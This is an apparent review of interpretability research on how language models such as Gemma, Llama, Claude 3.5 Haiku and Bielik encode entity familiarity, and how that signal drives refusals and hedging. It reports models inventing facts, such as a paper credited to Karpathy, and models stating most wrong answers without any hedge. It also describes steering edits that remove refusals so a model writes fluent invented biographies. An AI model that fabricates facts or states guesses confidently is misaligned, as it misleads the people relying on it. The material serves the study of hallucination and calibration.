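Google trained these SAEs on the base version of Gemma 2, which only continues text. The chat version was trained further, including on examples that encourage it to refuse when it lacks information. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version with the features from the base version on 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types, while the known-entity feature lowered them slightly.

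This suggests that the model could already distinguish known from unknown entities before it learned to refuse, and that later training connected refusals to that distinction. However, the added steering direction was about twice as long as the hidden state, so it outweighed everything else the model was representing at those tokens.

The model's answers about an obscure player, Leo Barnhorst, changed with steering strength. Without steering, the model gave his birthplace as Berlin. At a strength of 200, it output a statement that it had no access to real-time information. At 500, which is within the range Ferrando and colleagues used for the main experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it produced a garbled instruction about baseball.

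They also tested what happens without the direction. For every matrix *W* that writes into the hidden states, they subtracted the part that points along the unknown-entity direction *d*, which has length 1:

new *W* = *W* − *W* *d*ᵀ *d*

After this edit, no component of the model can write along *d*. Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering that the model normally uses the direction, because the edit doesn't push the hidden states to extreme values.

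The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Steering Llama with its known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

These features may control which facts the model retrieves. Each layer's attention is divided among several *attention heads*. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, a head in layer 18 retrieves words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and one in layer 20 retrieves "NBA" and "basketball". These heads attend more strongly to the names of known entities. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even for known names, and the known-entity feature increased it for unknown ones.

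Ferrando and colleagues compared these effects with those of steering by ten random features. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten did in both Gemma models, and significantly more than seven of them did in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten did in the smaller Gemma, and more than all ten did in Llama. In the larger Gemma, it lowered attention significantly more than only one of them did, though a different unknown-entity feature lowered it more than nine did. Reduced attention would explain why a model has no facts to give, but not why it refuses, since it could make up facts instead.

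### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues propose an explanation for the refusal itself. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sports Michael Jordan and the unknown Michael Batkin play, and mapped which features raised or lowered others on each prompt. In their account, the model declines by default. Features that are active in almost any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Features for unfamiliar names push it further in that direction.

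A familiar name turns this default off. Features related to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model writes "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the suppressing features, so the model writes an apology.

The account also explains why a model might invent an answer about someone it recognises. If a name activates the "known answer" features but the model lacks the fact the user wants, the default refusal is off and the model has to guess. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of this when Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. Several features that Jordan's name activates were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When they suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. When they activated the features for Josh Batson, the model invented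 a paper, and when they did so for Batkin, it named seemingly random sports, including chess.

Other interventions fit this account less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features failed to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Suppressing the "known answer" features for Jordan only sometimes produced words of doubt, such as "Underspecified". The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The mechanism may not carry over to other models either. If Llama 3.1 declined by default unless a name was familiar, steering with its known-entity feature should have reduced refusals, but it didn't.

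*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a partial replication in the base version of Gemma 2. Adding the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin, at double strength, raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. These features presumably include the ones that represent basketball, so the edit may simply have copied Jordan's sport. Removing them from the prompt about Jordan lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features had almost the same effect. The base model doesn't decline by default, so the experiment doesn't test the main part of Lindsey and colleagues' account.

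### How concentrated a layer's activity is

Researchers can also look for signs of familiarity without training an SAE or a probe. Brzezinka measured how evenly activity is spread across the neurons in an MLP layer when a Bielik model reaches the end of a question such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" The idea was that recalling a known entity might activate a few neurons strongly, while an unfamiliar name might activate many weakly.

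The calculation first turns each neuron's activation *a* into its share of the layer's total squared activation:

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ²

Two formulas then summarise how concentrated those shares are:

inverse participation ratio = Σ *p*ᵢ²

spectral entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

If a layer has four neurons with activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, and their shares of the total are 0.75, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.083. The inverse participation ratio is 0.58 and the spectral entropy is 0.84. If all four activations were equal, the ratio would fall to 0.25 and the entropy would rise to 1.39. Dividing 1 by the ratio gives the effective number of active neurons, which is 1.7 in the first case and 4 in the second. Spectral entropy has the same formula as semantic entropy, but it measures the spread of activity over neurons instead of the spread of answers over meanings.

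The better of the two measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for athletes, cities, writers and musicians in all four sizes of Bielik. Trained probes did only slightly better, at 0.99 to 1.00. But Brzezinka counted a difference in either direction as separation, so these scores don't show that famous names always produce the more concentrated activity.

The measures need no labels to score a name, but Brzezinka used labels to find the layer where they worked best. That search inflates the result. Even with randomly shuffled labels, the search reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 in 5% of trials. In a fairer test, with the layer chosen on half of the athletes and the measures tested on the other half, the AUROC was 0.93 to 0.97.

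The result at any particular layer can depend heavily on how extreme activations are handled. A few neurons can have extreme activations whatever the input, so Brzezinka capped values above the 99th percentile. With this cap, spectral entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 22 of the smallest model. Capping at the 95th percentile instead reduced that to 0.51, about the same as guessing, although another layer then reached 0.91.

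Famous and invented names are also easy to tell apart. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, repeated the test with real entities from every level of popularity, using the largest model from each of four families. The AUROC for dispersion fell to 0.66–0.75, while a trained probe reached 0.86–0.93. Dispersion is therefore a simple way to distinguish famous names from invented ones, but a probe recovers much more of the information in the activations.

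The Bielik models hardly ever refuse, so their familiarity signal can't be enough to produce refusals. To study how the signal relates to refusal, Brzezinka needed a model that does refuse.

### Turning familiarity up and down in Gemma-4-12B

Brzezinka chose Gemma-4-12B and the three groups of 42 athletes from the Bielik study: famous, obscure and invented. Subtracting the average hidden state for the obscure and invented athletes from the average for the famous ones gave a familiarity direction at layer 30. Steering added this direction, *d*, to each hidden state *h* at that layer:

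new *h* = *h* + α · (‖*h*‖ / √3840) · *d*

A hidden state in this model has 3,840 numbers, and *d* has length 1. A strength of 8 therefore adds a vector about 13% as long as the hidden state, and a strength of 24 adds one about 39% as long. These changes are much smaller than those in Gemma 2, but Brzezinka applied them at every token, including those of the answer as the model wrote it.

| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Steered towards "known" (α = 8) | Steered towards "unknown" (α = −24) |
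|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | – |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | – |

Refusals changed steadily with the strength of the steering. They rose from 24% to 100% for famous athletes and fell from 73% to zero for unfamiliar ones, a group that combines obscure and invented athletes. When the model stopped refusing, it still knew nothing about the unfamiliar athletes but wrote fluent biographies of them, and the share who received a coherent answer rose from 27% to 100%.

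Three random directions of the same length never caused a refusal, but they damaged the output. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, every answer with them was empty, repetitive, not in Polish or a jumble of tokens. This comparison shows that a large push in an arbitrary direction doesn't cause refusals, but Brzezinka acknowledges that it can't show familiarity is the only meaningful direction that does. A better control would be another direction that leaves the text readable, such as one separating athletes from musicians.

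Brzezinka also found a refusal direction at layer 44 by comparing unfamiliar athletes the model refused to describe with unfamiliar athletes it described anyway. The *cosine* between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the refusal and familiarity directions was −0.14, so the refusal direction is not just the familiarity direction at a later layer.

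Steering away from refusal at layer 44 halved refusals for unfamiliar athletes, from 73% to 36%. Steering towards it raised refusals for unfamiliar athletes by only 5 to 7 percentage points and had no effect for famous ones. The later direction can therefore suppress a refusal the model was likely to give, but can't readily create one.

Among unfamiliar athletes, familiarity readings from the middle layers barely predicted which ones the model would refuse to describe, with an AUROC of about 0.6, while readings from late layers predicted it at 0.96 to 0.98. Yet steering familiarity in the middle layers eliminated refusals for these same athletes. Steering along a direction can therefore control refusals even if ordinary variation in familiarity explains little about which questions the model refuses.

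### Detecting an invented name without refusing

Amplifying a model's internal signal that a name is invented often doesn't make it refuse, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and about matched real ones. A probe separated the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

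Adding the difference between the average hidden states for real and invented entities made the model refuse less, not more. One SAE feature was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals. The feature is in layer 22, after the heads in layers 18 and 20 that Ferrando and colleagues found retrieving facts. It may be a good indicator of invented entities but come too late to affect retrieval.

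Galeone and colleagues also compared two directions built from the model's output vocabulary. Their detection direction favours cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", over confident ones, such as "Paris". Their refusal direction favours words such as "cannot" over ones such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families.

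That number is weak evidence because the word lists overlap: both directions favour "I" and count against "The", which alone could produce a small positive cosine. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle doesn't predict whether steering will work. They could completely steer a choice between two output formats, even though the separately built detection and control directions were also almost at right angles.

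They then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal and steered with the result. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% without steering to 73% with it for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for more plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real entities. The rotation may have contributed little to these results, because in a smaller test with 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one answer.

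### Do ordinary refusals depend on these signals?

None of the steering experiments so far rules out the possibility that strong enough steering causes a refusal through some part of the model that ordinary questions never engage. To test this, Che and Li took the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had published and changed them only to values that occur naturally.

They first confirmed that the original steering increases refusals, from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. They then set the unknown-entity feature to about the 95th percentile of its ordinary activity, only at the last token of the name. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Setting the feature at that token to the extreme value that steering reaches raised refusals by 12 points. The full steering raised them by 46 points but also altered the tokens after the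 name, so much of its effect probably comes from those later tokens.

The known-entity feature failed a different test, which compared questions using a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", with questions using a rare name for the same thing, such as "BFP4F". With the common name, the feature was more active and the model answered correctly 11 percentage points more often. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of that gain in accuracy, but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it. The hidden state at that token therefore contained the useful information, but not in this feature.

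To test the signal's effect on refusals, Che and Li paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones and swapped the features' values between them. For example, one question might be about LeBron James and the other about an invented player, Wilson Brown. *Installing* the signal means copying the features' values from the Brown question into the James question to see whether the model starts to refuse. *Removing* it means copying them from the James question into the Brown question to see whether the model stops refusing. If ordinary refusals depended entirely on the signal, each swap would account for the whole difference in refusals between the two sets of questions.

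The SAE might have split familiarity across several features, so they ran the same test on a *dense direction*, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities.

| Signal | Difference in refusals | Reproduced by installing | Eliminated by removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity feature | 28 points | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-entity feature | 28 points | 5% | 20% |
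| Gemma 2 2B, dense direction | 28 points | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dense direction | 45 points | 89% | 7% |

The single features accounted for very little of the difference in refusals between known and unknown entities. In the 148 Gemma pairs, the model refused 41 more questions about unknown entities than about known ones. Installing the unknown-entity feature added a net five refusals, and removing it took away three. None of the four single-feature effects was clearly different from zero, although a sample this small could miss a modest effect. A similar edit to a direction for refusing instructions raised that kind of refusal by 29 points, so the method can detect effects at natural values.

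The dense directions did better, but their effects differed between the models. In Llama, installing the direction reproduced most of the difference in refusals, while removing it changed almost nothing. This would fit a model in which any of several signals can trigger a refusal, so that removing one leaves the others in place. In Gemma, removal mattered more than installation, so a refusal may need this signal together with something else. Familiarity therefore seems to contribute to ordinary refusals in both models, but in different ways, and in neither does a single signal seem to turn refusal on and off.

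Che and Li checked this by changing an earlier layer so that refusals fell, then restoring the dense direction in a later layer. If the earlier change had worked through that direction, restoring it should have brought the refusals back. Restoring it reversed only 26% of the change in Llama and 9% in Gemma, so most of the effect did not depend on that direction.

These swaps altered only the last token of the name, and a model may store the same information elsewhere. In Che and Li's test on refusing instructions, for example, zeroing the refusal direction at one token in one layer lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it from every token and layer lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues likewise saw a large drop in refusals when they prevented the whole model from writing along the unknown-entity direction. This is compatible with the weak effects at a single token, but such a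 broad edit also disables anything else in the model that uses the same direction.

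## Do the estimates measure knowledge, or fame and the look of a name?

Researchers usually find a familiarity signal by comparing names a model knows with names it doesn't. But famous names also occur far more often in training text, and invented ones may look odd or split into more tokens. A probe could get a high AUROC by detecting any of these differences rather than knowledge.

| What the probe may be detecting | What we would then expect | Control |
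|---|---|---|
| The spelling or length of the name | A classifier that sees only the letters does as well as the probe, and obscure real names look as familiar as famous ones | Train a classifier on the letters; compare famous names with obscure real ones |
| The wording of the question | The probe fails when the wording changes | Change the wording or language but keep the names |
| How often the name occurs in training text | Among equally common names, the score doesn't predict which ones the model answers correctly | Hold popularity constant |
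| How hard the question is for any model | A different model reading the same question predicts success equally well | Train the same kind of probe on a different model |

### Spelling and length

In the Bielik study, Brzezinka tried to make the invented athletes' names as long as the famous ones, but only partly succeeded. Token count alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68 in the two smaller models and 0.61 in the two larger ones, which split names into tokens differently. The dispersion measures, which track how concentrated a layer's activity is, reached at least 0.95 on the same names, so name length explains little of the result.

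A better control leaves out the invented names and compares famous entities with real but obscure ones. The lower-league athletes have ordinary Polish names, so spelling should not reveal that they are obscure. Dispersion still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. This is as good as the separation of famous from invented names, so odd spelling can't be the main reason for that separation.

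The spelling of a name may still affect the estimates. The models know almost nothing about either obscure or invented athletes, so a pure measure of familiarity should barely separate the two groups, but dispersion separated them with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. The invented names may follow slightly unusual patterns, or some of the obscure athletes may have appeared in the models' training data.

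Some of this separation could also be luck, because searching for the best layer and measure inflates the AUROC. Brzezinka shuffled the labels at random 10,000 times and repeated the search after each shuffle. The best AUROC averaged about 0.65, and in one shuffle in twenty it exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.70 to 0.72 across models. This threshold is the *permutation floor*, and a result below it could easily be chance.

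Famous and obscure names are separated far better than that, but the result for obscure and invented names is less secure. Brzezinka calculated the floor for famous and invented names, but a similar floor should apply to obscure and invented names because the groups are the same size. The smallest model scored 0.699, just below its floor of 0.701, while the three larger models scored 0.74 to 0.82, above theirs.

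Brzezinka later built a larger dataset of 1,440 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, 240 of them invented, with more closely matched token counts. A classifier that saw only short runs of letters still told real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786. Probes on the hidden states of four language models reached 0.859 to 0.934, so the hidden states contain information that this classifier could not get from the letters.

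That information may be about the name rather than the entity. A language model was trained on far more names than the letter classifier, so its hidden states may reflect that a surname is rare, or that it seldom goes with a certain first name, even if the person never appeared in its training data. Ruling this out requires testing real names that are new to the model, as Ferrando and colleagues did with songs released after Gemma 2's training cutoff. The unknown-entity feature was active for about half of the titles, so it responds to more than invented spelling.

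### The wording and language of the question

The Bielik prompts asked "Who is …?" about people and "What is …?" about cities. To see whether this mattered, Brzezinka trained probes on one kind of entity and tested them on another. The AUROC was at least 0.985 when probes were trained and tested on different groups of people (athletes, writers and musicians). But the AUROC of a probe trained on cities fell to 0.64 on athletes in the 7-billion-parameter model, and to 0.65 on musicians in the largest model.

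Either the wording or the difference between places and people could have caused these drops. Brzezinka therefore asked about cities and writers again, using "What do you know about …?" for both. Probes trained on writers now reached an AUROC of 0.999 to 1.000 on cities in all four models, so the wording had caused the drop in that direction. Probes trained on cities did less well on writers, with an AUROC of 0.98 in the smallest model and 0.82 in the largest. Brzezinka suggests this is because the hidden states for places vary less, so a probe trained on them learns a narrower cue, but did not test this.

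Changing the language of the question had little effect at first. Brzezinka replaced "Kim jest" with "Who is", kept the Polish names, and applied probes trained on one language to the other. In four Bielik and two Gemma-4 models, the probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC for separating famous names from invented ones. However, the test reused the training names, so a probe could have succeeded by recognizing individual names.

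On names the probes had not seen, the Bielik probes kept 98% to 100% of their AUROC, but the Gemma-4 probes kept 74% to 93%. Guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5, so this loss is larger than it looks. For example, a probe that scores 0.95 in its own language drops to 0.70 if it keeps 74%, and so loses more than half of its advantage over guessing. The signal in Gemma-4 therefore depends partly on how the question is phrased.

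Gemma-4's weaker signal on Polish entities doesn't seem to come from trouble with Polish questions, because asking in English left the signal unchanged or slightly weaker. Brzezinka changed only the wording around each name and never replaced "Warszawa" with "Warsaw", so the experiment doesn't test the effect of the name itself.

### Why fame and knowledge go together

Popularity is harder to separate from knowledge because it is one of the main causes of that knowledge. A model learns facts from text, and there is more text about famous entities. According to Brzezinka's summary, Mallen and colleagues found in 2023 that models answer more accurately about popular entities, and Kandpal and colleagues found the same year that models struggle to learn rare facts without many supporting documents.

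Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, connected frequency to what happens inside a model. They studied how well a simple formula could describe the way a model gets from an entity to a fact about it, such as from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet":

*o* ≈ *W* · *s* + *b*

Here *s* is the hidden state for the musician, and *o* is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the instrument. *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of numbers, and both are the same for every musician. If the formula works, the model represents the relation *linearly*. Merullo and colleagues estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples of each relation, then used them to edit hidden states to try to make the model say, for instance, that Miles Davis played the guitar. The share of successful edits measures how well the formula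 fits.

Across about two dozen relations, this share correlated more strongly with how often the two halves of a fact occurred together in the training text (0.82) than with how often the entity occurred at all (0.66). Over 90% of edits succeeded once the pairs in a relation had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether a relation reached that count early or late in training.

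This suggests that a model can lack a fact that rarely appears with a name, even if the name itself appears thousands of times in the training data. But a model can recall a fact without representing it linearly. Given a few worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the linear formula worked for only 44% and a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average.

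Most companies don't publish their training text, so researchers usually use Wikipedia page views as a substitute for how often an entity appears in it. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models assign higher probability to the names of entities with more page views. The rank correlation between page views and name probability averaged 0.70 across 22 models. This makes it harder to separate the effect of an entity's fame from the effect of how predictable its name is.

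Page views are a much worse proxy for training exposure when entities are obscure. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 entities occurred in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo models. The rank correlation between these counts and page views averaged 0.76 overall, but only 0.41 among the most common entities and 0.10 among the rarest. The overall figure is inflated because they kept only the 200 rarest and 200 most common of 5,000 entities of each type, and almost any measure of fame would separate such extremes.

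The models' own judgments were slightly better than page views for the rarest entities. When Mozafari and colleagues asked the larger OLMo model which of two entities was more popular, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the training counts. A language model can therefore contain information that page views miss about how often an entity appeared in its training data.

### Scores at ten levels of popularity

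Comparing famous names with invented ones can't show whether a familiarity score rises gradually with popularity. For the larger dataset, Brzezinka therefore sorted the 300 real entities of each kind into ten equal groups by twelve months of page views on Polish Wikipedia. Brzezinka trained the probes to distinguish the three most popular groups from invented names, then checked how closely the probes' scores followed page views among all the real entities.

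| Model family | Training | Rank correlation with page views | AUROC for real and invented names, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Focused on Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.93 |
| PLLuM | Other companies' models, trained further on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4 | Many languages | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | Many languages | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.86 |

Every model was given the same names, so spelling alone can't easily explain why scores rise with popularity in Bielik but hardly at all in Qwen3. Size doesn't explain the difference either, since Qwen3's correlation stayed near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Exposure to Polish text is a better explanation, especially as scores from two PLLuM models follow page views more closely than scores from the models they were built from. The probes' training favours popularity because the known examples are all popular, but the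 same training produced almost no link between scores and popularity in Gemma-4 or Qwen3.

The results for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 also give a reason to be cautious about testing probes with invented names. Their probes separated real names from invented ones well, but gave obscure entities about the same scores as popular ones. Qwen3-14B answered correctly only 16% of the time even for the most popular group, so it probably didn't recognize most of the obscure entities. Its probe may instead have detected something about how Brzezinka made up the names.

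In the largest Bielik model, accuracy rose with popularity much as the familiarity score did. On a subset of the dataset, the share of correct answers grew from 6% for the least popular group to 68% for the most popular. But popularity could produce both trends, even if the score contained no other information about what the model knows.

To check this, Brzezinka compared two ways of predicting which entities a model would get wrong, one using page views and the kind of entity, and the other also using the familiarity score. Adding the score improved the predictions by more than chance would readily explain, both for Bielik-11B (*p* = 0.013) and for Qwen3-14B (*p* < 0.001). These *p*-values don't show how large the improvement was, and the Qwen3 result relies on very few successes, because the model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 real entities.

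The familiarity score therefore adds information that page views lack, but it may still measure exposure. Page views are a poor guide to how often a model has encountered obscure entities, so a score that reflected training frequency more accurately would pass the same test. The same explanation could account for KEEN's advantage over page views. A stronger test would use an open model such as OLMo, count how often each entity occurs in its training text, and check whether the score predicts errors among entities with similar counts.

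### Could a different model make the same prediction?

A question that is hard for one model is often hard for others. If a separate model can predict from the question whether the answer will be correct, and does so as well as a probe on the answering model, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the answering model has privileged information about its own knowledge. The probe can still help predict errors.

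In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) made this comparison using a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. The encoder is too small to store many facts, but it can represent a question's topic and form. They trained two classifiers to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly, one on the encoder's output and the other on Llama's hidden states. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the encoder-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.888 for the one trained on Llama's hidden states.

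The encoder could do this well because Llama's accuracy varied greatly between subject areas, so recognizing the area was often sufficient. Incomplete answer keys can create similar shortcuts. For example, if the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as errors, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

When Seo and colleagues tested on subject areas absent from the training data, the encoder's AUROC fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. They subtract the encoder's AUROC from the probe's to estimate how much of the probe's performance comes from Llama itself, which gives 0.06 in the original test and 0.13 on the new areas. This estimate is rough, because a gain near the top of the scale may be harder to achieve than the same gain near 0.5. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that hidden states outperformed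 text embeddings mainly on unfamiliar topics.

The size of that advantage also depends on how capable the outside reader is. On mathematics problems, *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) found that probes beat BERT, an older and much smaller language model, by about 2 to 7 percentage points before the answering model had written anything. On logic puzzles, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used a stronger reader, a fine-tuned language model that read the first 48 tokens of another model's reasoning. This reader predicted success about as well as a probe on the other model's hidden states.

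Large models are not clearly better at predicting their own success either. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer exam questions correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Qwen2.5 72B on the same task. But Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done just as well. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge.

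Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) make the most informative comparison for factual questions in *Masked by Consensus*. For each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, they trained probes to predict whether the model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of one of the other two models given the same question. On three sets of factual questions, another model's hidden states worked about as well as the model's own for both Llama and Qwen. Gemma's own states were slightly better for predicting its correctness, but they were usually also the best outside predictor for the other two models, so they may just represent questions better.

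These results are close partly because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly will therefore usually be right about Llama too. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On those questions, probes of each model's own hidden states did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

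When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as another outside source, the original three models' own hidden states led by only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, and two of the nine differences were no longer statistically significant. The test also puts the outside model at a disadvantage. If Gemma's hidden states contain information about Gemma's own success, that information misleads a prediction of Llama's success on every question where one model succeeds and the other fails. The result is still evidence that hidden states contain some information specific to the model, but it doesn't show how much of that information the answering model has about itself.

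The advantage of the models' own hidden states was near zero in the early layers and appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model. We would expect this if the advantage came from retrieving facts, since models differ in the facts they have stored. On mathematics problems, where success depends more on working through the steps, the models' own hidden states had no consistent advantage.

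Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of the question a probe needs. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses …", and trained new probes on the answering model's hidden states for that sentence. These probes kept 54% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on one set of factual questions and about 75% on the other two. For example, an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.73 with 75% of the advantage left. Much of what the probes detect therefore comes from the people, places and things a question mentions, regardless of which fact it asks for.

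## Do models hedge where their knowledge is thin?

The names in a question can often be used to predict whether a model will answer it correctly, so a model could in principle hedge or decline when asked about an entity it knows little about. To test whether models do this, researchers estimate how much a model knows about each entity and compare that estimate with how often the model hedges or refuses when asked about it.

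Suppose a model can correctly answer seven of ten questions about a film. Ideally, it would answer those seven plainly and hedge or decline the other three. If it hedges on six, it is *over-hedging*, because at least three of those hedges are on answers it knows. If it hedges on none, it is *under-hedging*, because it presents three wrong answers as fact. A model with a knowledge score of *k* should ideally hedge or decline about 1 − *k* of the questions. But it could reach that share by hedging on three answers it knows and stating three wrong ones as fact, so we also need to check individual answers.

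### Knowledge scores and "I don't know"

Gottesman and Geva compared KEEN scores with hedging in Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B. They asked each model a set of questions about every entity and counted a reply as hedged if it contained any of twelve phrases, chosen by reading the models' replies. In both models, entities with a larger share of hedged replies tended to have lower KEEN scores. Gottesman and Geva suggest that models may hedge based on internal features similar to the ones KEEN uses.

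Part of this trend comes from how knowledge is measured. A reply of "I don't know" normally counts as a wrong answer, which lowers the accuracy that KEEN learns to predict. If a model often declines to answer questions about an entity, that entity will therefore tend to get a low score, even if the model could have answered some of the questions when pressed. A cleaner test would estimate knowledge from the answers a model gives when the prompt forbids it to decline.

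The twelve phrases also miss most ordinary hedges. They include "I don't know", "I'm not sure" and "clarify your question", but not "probably", "possibly" or "I think", so the result is more about refusals and requests for help than qualified answers. Some of the phrases, such as "can anyone help me", read like posts on a web forum. Pythia has no chat training and only continues text, so when it produces such a phrase it may be imitating a person asking the question, which tells us little about what Pythia knows.

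Phrase lists can also miscount refusals. Brzezinka first searched the Bielik models' answers for six refusal phrases, and the only match was a song title. A language model then classified all 2,520 answers and found two real refusals, both of which the list had missed. Phrase lists seem to work better where refusals are common. Brzezinka also compared a phrase list with a language model's classification on 60 answers from the steering experiments on Gemma-4-12B, and the two agreed on 95% of them.

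### A signal without a policy

Both of Bielik's refusals, one about an obscure athlete and the other about an invented one, came from the largest model, although even the smallest model has a clear familiarity signal. Brzezinka later found the same mismatch in other model families, using five answers about each of 240 real and 80 invented Polish entities.

| Model | Refusals about real entities | Refusals about invented entities | AUROC of a probe for real and invented entities |
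|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 | 0.93 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 | 0.86 |

The zero refusal counts come from phrase matching, which may have missed a few oddly worded refusals. Even so, Bielik has the clearest signal, although Gemma is the only model that refuses. Bielik lacks a *policy*, a learned tendency to turn that signal into a refusal. Training on more text doesn't necessarily produce one. Further training on Polish made PLLuM's familiarity scores follow popularity more closely, but the model still never refused.

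Gemma's refusals follow a pattern, but the pattern depends on more than its knowledge of the entity. The model refused 58% of the time on real athletes, 64% on writers and 52% on musicians, but only 3% on cities. Better knowledge of cities can't fully explain this gap. Of the 149 real entities that Gemma did answer about, only 13 received mostly correct answers. Nearly all of the 60 real cities must be among those 149, because Gemma so rarely refused on cities. Even if all 13 successes were cities, Gemma was wrong about most of the cities it described. Brzezinka interprets the pattern as a policy of caution about biographies that operates in addition to the knowledge signal.

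Gemma's refusals follow familiarity more closely within a single kind of entity. Among the athletes from the Bielik study, it refused all five times to describe 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. Those seven famous athletes mostly had low familiarity readings for their group (AUROC 0.955), so Gemma may know less about them than their fame in Poland suggests, and its refusals may not be over-hedging.

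Refusal policies also differ among the largest commercial models. Yona and colleagues plotted published results from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most of the leading models seldom refused and made many errors. The models whose answers were more reliable refused far more often, and so gave fewer correct answers overall.

### Hedges in ordinary answers

A model that rarely refuses could still word its weaker answers more cautiously. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, looked for this in five open models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions and told the models to be accurate and concise, but didn't mention uncertainty. Two of the researchers then marked each answer as right or wrong and labelled its wording.

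The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, with the share ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), so hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. But hedging separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.56, because most answers of both kinds were unhedged.

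Under-hedging was far more common than over-hedging. The reported rates imply that about 390 answers were wrong but unhedged, while about 70 were right but hedged.

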